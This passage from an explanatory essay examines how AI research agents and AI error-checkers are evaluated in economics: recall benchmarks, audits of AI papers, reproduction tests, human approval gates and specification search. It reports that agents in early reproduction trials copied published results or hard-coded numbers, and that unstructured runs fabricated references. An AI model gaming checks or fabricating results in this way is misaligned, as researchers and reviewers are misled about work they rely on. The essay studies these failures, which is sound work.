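Seeded errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, which have already slipped past an author and usually several reviewers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, from May 2025, used 91 natural errors from 83 published papers, each error serious enough to have prompted a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21 per cent of them with a precision of 6 per cent, and all the others scored near zero. CRED reports about 30 per cent recall for the first reasoning models, which are from roughly the same period. The fields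 and scoring rules differ, so the gap may have nothing to do with seeding, and much stronger models have appeared since. But a high score on seeded errors would be more convincing alongside a high score on a new collection of natural ones.

### Rising recall and falling cost

On CRED's papers with one error, recall rose from about 30 per cent to 99 per cent in roughly a year and a half. How much this helps a user depends on how many errors a paper contains. If a checker catches each error independently with probability *r*, it catches all five errors in a paper with probability *r*⁵. The last column of the table applies this to 1,000 hypothetical papers with five errors each.

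| Checker | Recall on CRED | Chance of catching all five errors | Papers with at least one missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models, early 2025 | about 30% | 0.2% | 998 |
| Best models, February 2026 | about 83% (one in six missed) | 40% | 598 |
| Codex 5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 99% | 95% | 49 |

A checker that misses one error in six can help an author improve a draft, but it is poor at certifying papers because it would leave something wrong in six of every ten. A checker that catches 99 per cent of errors would miss about 50 of the 5,000 in the batch, few enough that a government might reasonably consider relying on the checked papers. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's observation that each further nine of reliability takes about as much work as all the earlier ones together, so 99.9 per cent may be a long way off.

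The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real errors seldom are. If the checker's misses cluster in a few papers that it misinterprets, fewer papers will have missed errors, but each of those will have several.

Costs fell even faster. The lowest cost of reaching 50 per cent recall fell about 90-fold in a year, and the lowest cost of reaching 20 per cent fell more than 400-fold in eight months. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott identify the configurations that no other configuration beats on both price and recall. Combinations of several models, mostly open-weight ones, gave very good recall for their price.

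Several checkers together can find more errors than any one of them alone. Three checkers that each find half of the errors, independently of one another, would together find 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. The more the checkers miss the same errors, the smaller the gain. The combined list also contains every checker's false alarms, so somebody has to sort through more of them.

### What the 99 per cent does not cover

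Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott still consider reliability an open problem, and their tests with two errors per paper do not yet include every recent model. Papers with only one error are probably rare, and recall drops when a paper contains more than one. The table above is therefore optimistic. If recall per error fell from 99 to 90 per cent in papers with five errors, the chance of catching all five would fall from 95 to 59 per cent.

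Precision was measured on Codex 5.5 at its high setting, which had the best recall when it was chosen, but not on the newer model that reached 99 per cent recall. The newer model may have gained some of its recall by reporting more doubtful cases, and checking this would require measuring its precision.

Third, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the checker's confidence scores too poorly calibrated to decide when a person can skip a paper. This is a problem for any plan to reduce human review by sending people only the papers with low-confidence verdicts. If a checker is well calibrated, about 95 per cent of the verdicts it gives with 95 per cent confidence are right. Suppose it declares 800 of 1,000 papers sound at that confidence. If it is well calibrated, about 40 of the 800 contain an error that it missed. If it is right only 70 per cent of the time, 240 do, and nobody will review them.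 Until calibration improves, users could have people review a random sample of the papers that the checker passed to estimate what it misses.

A recall figure also applies only to the kinds of errors in the codebook, and better models will not remove that limit. Suppose a batch of papers contains 100 serious errors, 60 of kinds in the codebook and 40 of other kinds. A checker with 99 per cent recall on the benchmark finds about 59 of the 60. The benchmark doesn't test for the other 40, so the checker might find all of them or none, and its recall on the whole batch could be anything from 59 to 99 per cent.

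Some premise errors could go into a codebook. A benchmark's author could take a sound study of a training scheme, delete the column for the earlier year and see whether a checker flags the missing data on trainees' earnings before they entered. But somebody has to think of an error before seeding it, and few people would have thought to list an election that never took place, like the one in the forged Ottoman paper. The error of giving a study of earnings to a minister who wanted people in work is even harder to include, because the checker would also need the minister's brief. APE's agents choose their own questions, so they have no such brief.

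Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott accept that some things can't be verified even in principle, but their argument is about claims with a ground truth, such as a claim to have used Census data. The claim that a certain outcome was the right one to study has no ground truth, or at least none that an outsider can look up.

A checker's failure to find an error is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a way of using AI agents for economic theory, reports this limit in its own verifier, a second model that tries to break each claim. A claim that passes has only survived the attempts made, and the verifier would miss an error that both models share. The verifier also raised false alarms over differences in notation and flagged results for lacking generality they didn't need. A person had to sort the real objections from the rest, and nobody measured how well that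 person did it.

### A thousand AI papers and a hundred human ones

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott have since run an AI verifier on the whole APE collection. *The Economist* reports that all 1,000 papers had errors and that 842 had at least one severe error, including errors that invalidated the main result.

When Bianchi and colleagues ran their checker on 2,500 papers from leading machine-learning venues, it reported at least one mistake in 99.2 per cent of them, though most of the mistakes were minor. This result is less damning than it sounds, because almost any long technical paper contains a slip somewhere, and a checker that raises even a few false alarms per paper will flag nearly every paper.

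The count of 842 is harder to attribute to false reports. Even if the verifier reported a severe error in half of the papers that had none, and found nearly all the papers that did have one, about 700 of the 1,000 would still have to contain a severe error, because 700 true reports and 150 false ones add up to roughly the observed total. The verifier would have to be far worse than any of the tested checkers described here for most of the collection to be sound. The project carries a warning against using its papers for policy, and on this evidence governments should heed it.

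Eleven models had reviewed the collection before the scan. If the scan is roughly right, they let through a great many papers with severe errors. This supports the demand for checkers that are themselves tested, since a review by eleven models sounds reassuring but evidently was not enough.

To see how human economists compare, *The Economist* worked with Refine, a firm that sells research checking and was founded by the economic theorist Ben Golub. Refine randomly selected 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed each paper, and a person then checked it for serious errors. They flagged 4,158 issues, nearly 42 per paper, many of them problems of interpretation or mismatches between text and tables. One paper in ten contained at least one grave error.

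*The Economist* warns that the exercises behind the 84 per cent and 10 per cent figures are not directly comparable, and there are several reasons to agree. One therefore cannot conclude from them that AI papers are eight times as likely to be badly wrong.

The journal papers had been accepted by editors and referees at the most selective journals in the field, whereas the APE papers were everything a project produced. A fairer human comparison would be a random set of first drafts, including those that no journal would take. The two exercises also used different checkers, and there is no evidence that a "severe" error in one would count as "grave" in the other. The threshold can greatly affect the error rate. Bianchi and colleagues found a "potentially substantive" mistake in between 24 and 36 per cent of papers, depending on the venue, and a stricter definition would have given a lower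 figure.

Human review probably lowered the count for the journal papers by removing false alarms. The AI models may also have missed more errors in those papers, since specialists who have spent years on a paper tend to make mistakes that are harder to spot than those of an agent working alone. Refine has a commercial interest in showing that published papers need checking, but that would raise its count and make human economists look worse.

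The gap is large enough that some of it is probably real. Measuring it would require one checker with known recall and precision, one severity scale, and a mixed set of AI papers and human drafts with the authors' names removed. The comparison would still cover only errors, and another study of APE papers attributes most of their shortfall against published work to their ideas.

### Rebuilding an analysis from its description

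Checkers that read a paper can miss problems that appear as soon as someone tries to repeat the work. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can reproduce published results from the original data and a description of the methods, without the authors' code.

The study used 48 papers in economics and political science that the Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published research, had already confirmed to be reproducible with the original code. A language model extracted the methods from each paper and left out all results and conclusions. Another step copied the tables and blanked every number. An agent then received the methods, the empty tables and the data, and had to write a program to fill in the tables.

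The blanks were necessary because agents in early trials often copied the published results when they could see them. To catch cheating in the final version, the researchers searched each agent's record for forbidden files and websites, had a model review the runs, and inspected suspicious ones by hand. A separate audit looked for results that agents had typed into their programs instead of computing. None of this stops a model from reproducing results from a paper in its training data, so the team also tried ten papers from the *Economic Journal*, half of them published after the models' training data ended.

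The comparison with the original tables was mechanical, and no model decided whether a result was close enough. A number within 2 per cent of the original got an A, one within 20 per cent a B, and so on down to E for a deviation above 60 per cent or the wrong sign. A missing value got an F. This grading can be harsh on small effects. If the original estimate is 0.01 and the agent gets −0.01, the grade is E even though both may be indistinguishable from zero. For regression coefficients, the team therefore also measured the difference in units of the original standard error, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty.

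The three agents that most often matched the sign of the original coefficient did so in 85 to 91 per cent of cases. The best agent overall, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 working through a program called OpenCode, produced an estimate inside the original's 95 per cent confidence interval (within 1.96 standard errors) more than 80 per cent of the time. The same model did worse with two other programs, so a benchmark score applies to the model and its software together and may not hold if a user changes the software.

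When the numbers differed, another model compared the original code, the agent's code and the paper to find out why. Kohler and colleagues attribute most of the errors to papers that described their methods incompletely, and fewer to agents that misread or ignored the description. *The Economist* reports a roughly equal split, with human error making up a growing share as the models improve. The two accounts may differ because they include different agents. Because a model made the attributions, their accuracy also depends on how well it compared the code and the paper.

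A "human error" here is usually missing data, or text that omits or contradicts what the code does. It seldom means that the published result is wrong, since the original code did produce the published tables. A typical omission is an unexplained value for "no answer" in an income variable, like the one that could have misled the agents in the immigration study. Such gaps still matter for checking AI research, because a reader who has only the paper relies on a description that may not match the analysis.

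Rebuilding an analysis tests the estimation layer well, and also tests whether the paper describes that layer accurately. It cannot test the premises in that description, so an agent that rebuilt the flawed training study would still earn an A.

Where the code is available, automated checking can already cover most of a field. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a model on 4,452 packages of data and code from five economics journals. The model repeated the calculations, compared the results with the published findings and tested how sensitive the results were to changes. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, nearly four in five. That count does not separate rounding differences from errors that change a conclusion, so it is better evidence of the method's reach than of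 the state of economics. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which did not endorse the results.

### An audit without a test of the auditors

In October 2026, anonymous auditors published an AI audit of 138 papers by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists whose estimates of top wealth are used in arguments for a wealth tax. According to the method quoted in Cowen (2026), *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each audited every paper without seeing the other's work, recomputing the main numbers from the authors' files where they could. A third agent then tried to refute each reported problem and discarded those it could refute. The audit listed 2,035 problems, 147 of them serious enough to change a headline number.

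Pielke notes in *The Coming Replication Revolution* that the auditors posted their findings but not the code or data. Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job" and pointed out that it appeared six days before a vote on a wealth tax in California. The auditors concluded that the direction of the main results generally holds up, but their size often does not.

The design is careful, and an adjudicator that tries to refute each finding should remove many false alarms. But the description of the method that Cowen quotes gives no recall or precision, so readers cannot tell how many of the 2,035 problems are real. At the 83 per cent precision that Bianchi and colleagues measured for a different checker in a different field, about 340 would be false. The audit also reports that 97 per cent of the major and moderate errors with a clear direction overstate the paper's claim. That could reflect a bias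 in the research, or the models may flag overstatement more readily than understatement. Seeding equal numbers of both kinds of error into comparable papers would help distinguish these explanations, and would take little work compared with auditing 138 papers twice.

Such a test would not settle the whole dispute. By Pielke's account, the audit classed 53 of the 147 serious problems as major defects and the other 94 as contested choices, such as an assumption economists might make to estimate something the data do not record. A benchmark needs an answer key to score a checker, and competent economists would disagree on the answers for most of those 94.

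## The case for human decisions at fixed points in the project

Research involves contested choices for which a benchmark has no answer key. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, argue that people should make these choices at set points in a project, where possible before anyone can see the results. They hold that the reliability of AI-assisted social science depends on who may decide what, and when. A better model helps, but the soundness of a given model's papers can also depend heavily on which decisions the system leaves to it.

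Their main instrument is the human gate, a point in a project that the work cannot pass until a person approves it.

### Who decides what

The three economists built HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), a system in which language models propose research questions, criticise the identification strategy, interpret the estimates and write the paper. Fixed code builds the dataset and runs the estimation, and the system saves the scripts for others to rerun. A human investigator controls three gates: the choice of question, the identification strategy and the decision to publish.

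The investigator chooses the question before any estimates exist and approves the identification strategy before seeing the final estimates. This prevents anyone from picking a design because it gave a welcome answer. Zhu and colleagues compare this to preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see its results, except that here the software enforces the commitment.

However, the order of decisions protects only a single run. In *HLER*, which describes an earlier version of the system, Zhu and Wang (2026) concede that the gates do not solve multiple testing. An investigator could put twenty questions through the system and publish the one that produced a significant result. At the reported cost of $0.80 to $1.50 per run, the model fees would be at most $30. The system logs the questions the investigator passed over, so an outsider with access to the log could notice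 the selective reporting.

The earlier version had no identification gate, and its main example suggests why one was worth adding. A researcher approved the question of whether education reduces the "occupational gender gap" among rural women in China. As Zhu and Wang describe it, the regression related changes in a person's education to changes in that person's occupation. This measures a gender gap only if the analysis also compares women with men, and adults whose education never changes add little to the estimate. Over three revisions, the system's reviewer raised its score for identification from 3.2 to 5.8 out of 10. The reviewer was the same model that had written the paper, and no person had to approve the design.

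### The experiment

Zhu and colleagues fixed the design, hypotheses and scoring rules in advance, then tested the later system in 280 runs, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The main experiment had 200 runs, half with the full structure and half without it. In the unstructured version, the model wrote its own code for data and estimation, and the project moved from stage to stage without anyone's approval. Both versions used the same prompts for the reasoning tasks they shared.

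Three experts in economics or quantitative social science rated every run. They judged whether the available data could answer the question, whether the identification strategy was credible, and whether the text, references and estimates were consistent. A majority decided each criterion. The raters' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.67, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

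| | Without the structure | With the structure |
|---|---|---|
| Question feasible with the data | 37% | 83% |
| Identification strategy credible | 31% | 65% |
| Output consistent | 29% | 78% |
| Run counted as a failure | 72% | 16% |

Zhu and colleagues ran each version 25 times on each dataset. They expected the structure to help most with data that rarely appeared in the model's training data. They could not observe the training data, so they roughly estimated the model's familiarity with each dataset from the number of search results for it in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature.

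| Dataset | PubMed results | Failures without the structure | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank (health data on about 500,000 people) | 18,601 | 64% | 12% |
| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 15,772 | 72% | 16% |
| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 5,175 | 64% | 20% |
| Liaoning population registers, about 1749 to 1909 | 2 | 88% | 16% |

The gap was widest for the Liaoning registers, as predicted. But it was narrowest for the retirement study, which has far fewer search results than UK Biobank or the nutrition survey. The pattern therefore depends on one unusual dataset, and Zhu and colleagues call it suggestive.

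### What counted as a failure

Two figures for the runs with the structure seem to conflict, because 35 per cent failed on identification but only 16 per cent counted as failures. The figures for the unstructured runs do not conflict, since 71 per cent failed on consistency, the most common fault, and 72 per cent counted as failures.

The explanation is in the scoring rules, which count a run as a failure only if the system approved or advanced an output with a critical defect. If the investigator refused publication because of a design flaw, Zhu and colleagues scored the run as a success, which they call failure containment. At least 19 of the 100 structured runs failed on identification without counting as failures, so investigators must have withheld at least 19, unless the raters treated some failed criteria as less than critical, a category the rubric does not include. The paper does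 not report how many runs the investigators withheld.

Scoring a refusal as a success is reasonable if the aim is to protect readers, since an unpublished paper can't mislead them. But the unstructured version had no way to refuse, so the fall from 72 to 16 per cent reflects both fewer flawed projects and flawed projects that a person stopped. At least 35 per cent of structured runs had some flaw. The share could have been as high as 74 per cent if the three kinds of flaw never occurred together, though in the unstructured runs they nearly always did. So the structure at best roughly halved the rate of flawed work, and refusals account for the rest of the fall.

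The risk to someone reading an approved paper is also higher than 16 per cent, because the denominator includes the withheld runs. If investigators withheld 19 of the 100 runs, 16 of the remaining 81 were flawed, or about one in five. If they withheld 40, 16 of the remaining 60 were flawed, or more than one in four.

The failure rate alone can't show how well the investigators judged projects, because a gate that rejected every paper would have a failure rate of zero. We would also need to know how many sound projects they stopped along with the flawed ones, and the paper doesn't give that number either. The raters were not told which version had produced a run, but they could have inferred it when a record ended in a human refusal, which only the structured version allowed.

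### Which part of the structure did the work

The remaining 80 runs separated the gates from the fixed code, using the two Chinese surveys. Each of the four combinations had 20 runs.

| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| Model-written code for data | 45% failed | 70% failed |

Fixed code made a larger difference than gates. It prevented five failures in 20 runs when gates were present and seven when they were not, while gates prevented three failures with fixed code and five without it. With so few runs, the three-failure difference between 20 and 35 per cent could easily be chance. Only the difference between having both features and having neither is clearly too large to be chance. Some of the gates' benefit may also come from the rule that scores a refusal as a success.

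Removing both the gates and the fixed code raised the failure rate by 50 percentage points, more than the 40-point sum of the effects of removing each alone. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as tentative evidence that the two are complementary, meaning that each makes the other more useful. Measured in percentage points, however, gates cut failures by 25 points without fixed code and by only 15 with it, so each feature seems to have partly made up for the absence of the other. The difference amounts to two runs, too few to settle the matter, and Zhu and colleagues also call the result exploratory.

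It is also unclear how the fixed code helped. In the main experiment, the raters named data processing as the chief fault in only one failed run of each version. Zhu and colleagues take this as confirmation that fixed code is reliable, but the unstructured version, in which the model wrote the code, did equally well on this measure. The raters recorded only the most serious fault in each failed run, so some coding errors may have gone unrecorded.

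Runs with fabricated references or facts fell the most, from 21 to 3, followed by runs whose text misinterpreted the estimates, from 18 to 3. Reference lookups and automated comparisons of text with tables could catch many of these errors without a person. Runs with infeasible questions fell from 17 to 4, and runs with identification failures fell from 15 to 5. These problems are closer to premise errors, so they make a stronger case for human decisions at fixed points.

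Even infeasible questions may often be preventable automatically. In the earlier study, Zhu and Wang gave the model an inventory and statistical summary of each dataset before it proposed any questions. Of its 79 questions, 69 were feasible, compared with 34 of 82 when it had only the dataset's name and a broad topic, and the improvement involved no human decision.

### How much attention a gate should get

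Zhu and colleagues also offer a mathematical model of how an investigator should divide a fixed amount of effort between a gate for one stage of the project and general oversight of the whole. Their formula for the share to spend at the gate is:

λ* = (1/ψ_A) × ln(χ*n*ψ_A / ψ_Z)

Here *n* is the number of candidate outputs the AI system generates for the stage, and χ is higher when the candidates are more alike in quality. The terms ψ_A and ψ_Z measure how productive effort is at the gate and in general oversight, respectively.

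The formula comes from a trade-off between general oversight, which improves the whole project, and effort at the gate, which reduces the burden of sorting and combining the candidates. The model sets this burden at χ*n*e^(−ψ_Aλ), so the first units of effort at the gate remove much of it and later units remove less. The best share is the point at which a little more effort would help equally in either place.

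Suppose *n* = 5, χ = 2, ψ_A = 4 and ψ_Z = 2. The fraction inside the logarithm is 2 × 5 × 4 / 2 = 20, and its natural logarithm is about 3. Dividing by 4 gives 0.75, so the investigator should spend three quarters of the effort at the gate. With two candidates instead of five, the share falls to 52 per cent. If general oversight were twenty times as productive, with ψ_Z at 40, the share would be zero and the stage should have no gate. The model therefore allows for full automation when a gate adds too little.

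These numbers are invented. The model is simplified, and nobody has estimated its four quantities for a real project. The experiment did not record how investigators divided their time, so it did not test the formula. The model implies that gates prevent more failures when the data are unfamiliar, but not that gates should get a larger share of effort there, because the formula for that share does not depend on familiarity.

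The formula applies to a gate whose position is already chosen. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) formulates the related problem of choosing which stages a person should review when each review takes resources and there are too many stages to review them all.

### A health insurance claim that a gate stopped

In one run on the nutrition survey, the system proposed studying whether a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation, measured by a protein in the blood. It would compare rural residents, who were eligible for the scheme, with urban residents before and after the scheme began around 2006. The question was plausible and the outcome was an objective measurement, so the investigator approved it at the question gate.

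As in the training example, the comparison assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the scheme. The fixed code tested whether they were already diverging before the scheme, and the assumption clearly failed. One pre-scheme coefficient was four standard errors from zero.

Although the models had this result, their early drafts understated the problem and offered restricting the sample as a possible fix. It took several rounds of review for the models to treat the problem as a reason not to publish. The investigator then refused approval at the publication gate because the estimates could not show an effect of the insurance.

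The test result was available at the identification stage, yet the project went on to estimation and several drafts. Zhu and colleagues do not explain why the identification gate did not stop it. The case supports giving a person the power to refuse, but it is weak evidence that deciding before the results are visible helps, because the refusal came afterwards.

The outcome was different in a second case, where the system studied whether insurance for urban employees led older people to use more outpatient care, using machine learning to adjust for other differences between people. People's insurance often changed when they retired, and many retire because their health has worsened, so illness could explain both the change in insurance and the extra care. The models' own reviews eventually led the paper to claim only an association, without a gate. This was more honest than the first draft,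 but it left the original question unanswered.

### A false premise planted in a theory project

The same three economists later built a gated system for economic theory and tested whether it would catch a false premise. In *pAI-Econ-claude*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave five tasks to this system and to an ordinary AI agent running the same model. One task asked for a theory of nutrition labels in the American candy market, which the prompt described as a monopoly. Several firms actually compete in that market.

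The ordinary agent accepted the premise and built a theory of a monopolist. In the gated system, a model assigned to check institutional facts rejected the premise before the system built a theory, and a researcher confirmed the change to two competing firms. This correction affected the answer, because only a third of the shift towards healthier products remained once rival firms could adjust their prices.

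A model detected the error here, and the researcher only had to agree. If that researcher belonged to the team that had planted the error, agreeing required no judgement. The case is better evidence for checking premises early, while they are easy to change, than for human insight. For a related reason, Zhu and colleagues limit the role of their AI checkers. They write that a checker with no sure way of knowing the truth "may diagnose and may not certify". They require human decisions only for choices that are hard to reverse, above all the choice of equilibrium concept. This is the assumption about how people's decisions fit together, and every later result in a theory depends on it.

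An AI model and a human economist who knew the team compared the papers without knowing which system had written them. Both preferred the gated version in four of the five tasks. The exception was a task on why children of similar ability receive different amounts of schooling in urban and rural China. The gated system reduced the problem to a neat model that left out much of what made it interesting, such as school quality and families' access to credit, and still contained errors. The team, also without knowing which paper was which, had at first favoured the gated paper for its polish.

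### Objections and replies

All 280 runs of the main study used one model. Zhu and colleagues accept that the failure rates depend on the model, but expect the general pattern to hold for others. It may hold for identification, which none of the newer agents described earlier has mastered. The overall gap is less certain to persist, because fabrication was the most common failure in the unstructured runs and outright invention of results was rare in the studies of later agents. Zhu and colleagues used newer models for four of the five theory tasks.

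A more serious objection is that Zhu and colleagues did not record how long the investigators spent at each gate or what they looked at, and did not test whether two of them would have reached the same decision. They reply that their claim is about the design of the workflow, not the psychology of the people in it. This fairly describes what the experiment tested, but an institution that wants to copy the system needs to know what sort of investigator it requires and how much of that person's time.

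Ding and colleagues complain that developers often cite a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without specifying what the person verifies, what information they see or how anyone tracks their accuracy. HLER specifies what the person approves and which results stay hidden until then, but it doesn't measure the person's accuracy. This gap matters because people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. According to the log of one of the theory tasks, the researcher approved the early checkpoints without correcting anything substantive, and only later automated checks revealed the serious problem.

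Better records of human decisions would help auditors find out how often an investigator's approvals turned out to be wrong. The system in *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, has five human checkpoints and stores who made each decision, when, why and on which version of the work.

The other main objection is that human gates require too much time and model usage. A run of HLER takes 20 to 25 minutes and costs no more than $1.50 in model fees, but these figures leave out the investigator's time. If an investigator spent half an hour at each of three gates, a collection of 1,000 papers like the one from Zurich would need 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. *SciΠvot* (2026) makes the general point that frequent intervention limits how many projects one scientist can supervise. In the theory study, the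 gated system also used 4.6 to 18 times as much of the team's model allowance as the ordinary agent, and Zhu and colleagues do not claim that the extra usage was worthwhile.

Some developers would set only a few fixed gates, where a mistake would be hardest to undo. Others would let human involvement vary with each project's needs. *PaperClaw* (2026) compares a fully autonomous run with one that a person steered, and both scored 7.0 overall. An autonomous run that had stalled before producing any results scored 3.0, which suggests that steering mainly helps the weakest projects. But the comparison covered only a few papers on different topics, so the tie is weak evidence that people add nothing to a good run.

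*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) offers one mode with three fixed checkpoints and another that pauses only when the system's estimated uncertainty is high. The second mode takes less of the investigator's attention, but it would not pause for a false premise if the estimated uncertainty was low. It also adapts to the investigator's past decisions, pausing less often at stages the investigator usually approves. If the investigator approved those stages out of fatigue, the system would pause less often where nobody had been checking the work.

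## The case for committing to the analyses in advance and running them all

An investigator at a human gate sees the analysis that the agent put forward, but may not see how many others it tried first. Even if every analysis was defensible, reporting only the favourable ones can make a false claim look well supported. Some economists and statisticians therefore want researchers to list the defensible analyses before seeing any results, run them all and disclose everything.

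### Why a table of robustness checks used to persuade

Empirical papers in economics usually include a table of robustness checks, but readers never see the checks that the author ran and left out. That mattered less when each check took a person time and effort, because few authors could keep searching until they had a full table of favourable results for a false claim. AI agents remove most of that labour. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) calls it "trivial" to have Claude Code replicate a paper and then add any variations the user wants.

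A test at the usual threshold of p < 0.05 comes out significant 5 per cent of the time when there is no effect. If a researcher runs *n* independent tests of a nonexistent effect, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51 per cent for 14 tests and 92 per cent for 50. The specifications in a single study share data, so their results tend to be correlated and the chance rises more slowly.

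A stricter threshold helps less than one might expect. If journals required a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05, it would take 500 independent tests instead of 50 to have a 92 per cent chance of at least one false positive. Ten times the work might have deterred a person, but an agent can do it with little effort.

Authors have good reason to search for analyses that give non-null results. In *It must be very hard to publish null results* (2026), Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock used language models to extract the findings of about 100,000 political science articles from 2010 to 2024. Fewer than 2 per cent of the articles that used statistical methods reported only null findings in their abstracts.

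### From 50 checks to 7,000

Nic Fishman, a statistician at Harvard, and Gabriel Sekeres, an economist at Cornell, have modelled how easy testing affects a journal's standards. Sekeres's *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing* sets out a simple version in which an editor sees only the tests an author chooses to submit.

Suppose one in five hypotheses is true, and a single test favours a true hypothesis 80 per cent of the time and a false one 5 per cent of the time. The journal requires five favourable tests. If the author ran only five and all were favourable, the hypothesis is almost certainly true. But if an agent ran 200 and the author submitted five favourable ones, a false hypothesis would meet the requirement 97 per cent of the time. The probability that an accepted hypothesis is true would then rise only from 20 per cent to 20.4 per cent. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) derives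 the same limit, in which a significant finding makes a claim no more credible if the researcher can search without end and never publishes a null result along the way.

To keep the requirement meaningful, the journal has to raise the number of checks roughly in line with how many the author can run. Fishman and Sekeres estimate this increase in a working paper, which dyb summarizes in the blog post *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*. Their starting figure of 50 is the median number of regressions that authors reported. To estimate how much less work a check now takes, they compared an agent that reproduced a paper in 14 minutes with the fastest human reanalysis in a set of 41 papers, which took 40 hours. The agent was about 172 times as fast.

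Fishman and Sekeres put the cost ratio into a model fitted to results from roughly 100 economics papers. The model allows for the strength of typical results and the correlation between specifications. Under this model, keeping false claims at 5 per cent of those accepted requires 6,994 favourable checks, compared with the 8,600 obtained by multiplying 50 by 172.

The figure of 172 rests on one timing of one agent. It is conservative because it uses the fastest human, while the average reanalysis took 13 days. However, it compares whole reproductions, and the model uses the cost of one more test. A researcher with working code can often run another regression in minutes without an agent, so that cost may have fallen by much less. Fishman and Sekeres use the figure of 7,000 to illustrate why counting checks no longer works, and do not want journals to demand that many.

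One proposal is that journals audit the full set of reasonable specifications. An AI agent lists the specifications before any are run, and a second agent checks and edits the list. The software then runs only the listed specifications and keeps a tamper-evident record, which another agent inspects for departures from the plan. In a test on 39 economics papers that human teams had already reanalysed, most of the test statistics were close to those the human teams had obtained.

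An editor can request tests at random from the fixed list, as Sekeres suggests, instead of reading every result. In the example above, one favourable test chosen by the editor raises the probability that the hypothesis is true from 20 to 80 per cent, and a second raises it above 98 per cent. Two tests chosen this way are stronger evidence than five chosen by the author, because the author could not pick those two for their results.

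Sekeres acknowledges that the author may still have examined many hypotheses and submitted the one whose list looked best. If a false hypothesis has a 1 per cent chance of passing a complete audit, an author with 100 false hypotheses has a 63 per cent chance that at least one passes. The editor would also need to know which hypotheses the author had dropped.

### Preregistration when an agent does the work

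Vaccaro (2026) notes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, as one would expect if publishing a plan before collecting the data reduces selective reporting.

Vaccaro's template is for experiments in which AI agents are the subjects, but most of it would also suit projects in which an agent is the researcher. Researchers must specify the exact model version, the full prompt, the settings, the limits on retries, and the rules for excluding data and reaching a verdict. The prompt belongs in the plan because an instruction to seek support can change an agent's verdict while barely changing its estimates, as the immigration experiment showed. Researchers must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. To illustrate the need, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of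 an experiment on whether language models' answers drift towards a number mentioned earlier, and the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative depending on the version.

A plan is less convincing if the data already exist, as they do for most policy evaluations. An agent could run every analysis in an afternoon and then register the one with the most favorable result. The date on the plan wouldn't show that the plan came before the analyses unless somebody had controlled the agent's access to the data.

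Another option is to let the agent search and record everything it does. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, combines a log of the search with a final test on data that the agent has not used. In its example, agents found ways to combine economic forecasts that beat the original study's benchmarks. This approach suits forecasting, where later outcomes show which method did best. It is less suited to measuring the effect of a training scheme, because held-out data can show whether a pattern persists but not what trainees would have earned without the scheme.

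A complete log also has to constrain what the paper claims. In 36 runs of the research agent described in *OmniScientist* (2026), coded checks compared the agent's claims with its results. Two thirds of their rejections concerned how the agent selected results, typically because it had run many analyses and treated a nonsignificant one as a finding.

### Mapping the choices instead of polling the agents

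A preregistered plan may commit to a single specification even when dozens of others are equally reasonable. Multiverse analysis runs all the defensible specifications and reports how the result varies. The number of specifications is the product of the number of options for each choice, so four choices with two options each, one with three and one with four give 2⁴ × 3 × 4 = 192.

A simpler idea would be to give many agents the same question and see whether they agree. Ruijiang Gao and Steven Chong Xiao, of the University of Texas at Dallas, tried this with 150 copies of Claude Code and first reported the results in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (2026). Each agent used the same data to test six hypotheses about how trading in a large American stock fund had changed between 2015 and 2024.

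The agents disagreed mostly because of a few identifiable choices. To test a hypothesis about trading volume, some agents measured volume in dollars and others in shares, which can give different trends when the share price changes. That choice explained 95 per cent of the variation in their estimates, and agents that chose the same measure got almost identical results.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), Gao and Xiao tried to bring the agents' estimates closer together. Written reviews by other AI agents left the spread almost unchanged. It shrank sharply after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, but largely because they copied them. A reader who saw only the final round might have mistaken the agreement for independent confirmation.

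The result of polling agents also depends on which model they use. The two Claude models in the experiment consistently favored particular measures, and together the agents explored a narrower range of choices than human teams had. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) are more positive in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, reporting that agents capture much of the variation in human researchers' analyses. Even so, the number of agents that pick an option is a poor guide to how good it is.

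Gao and Xiao had one agent list the analytic choices in a paper and another decide which options were valid before any agent estimated results. On ten published studies with replication packages, this took hours of agent time and tens of dollars per paper. Five of the ten papers had explicitly claimed a robustness that their own data did not support.

### What happened to 324 finance papers

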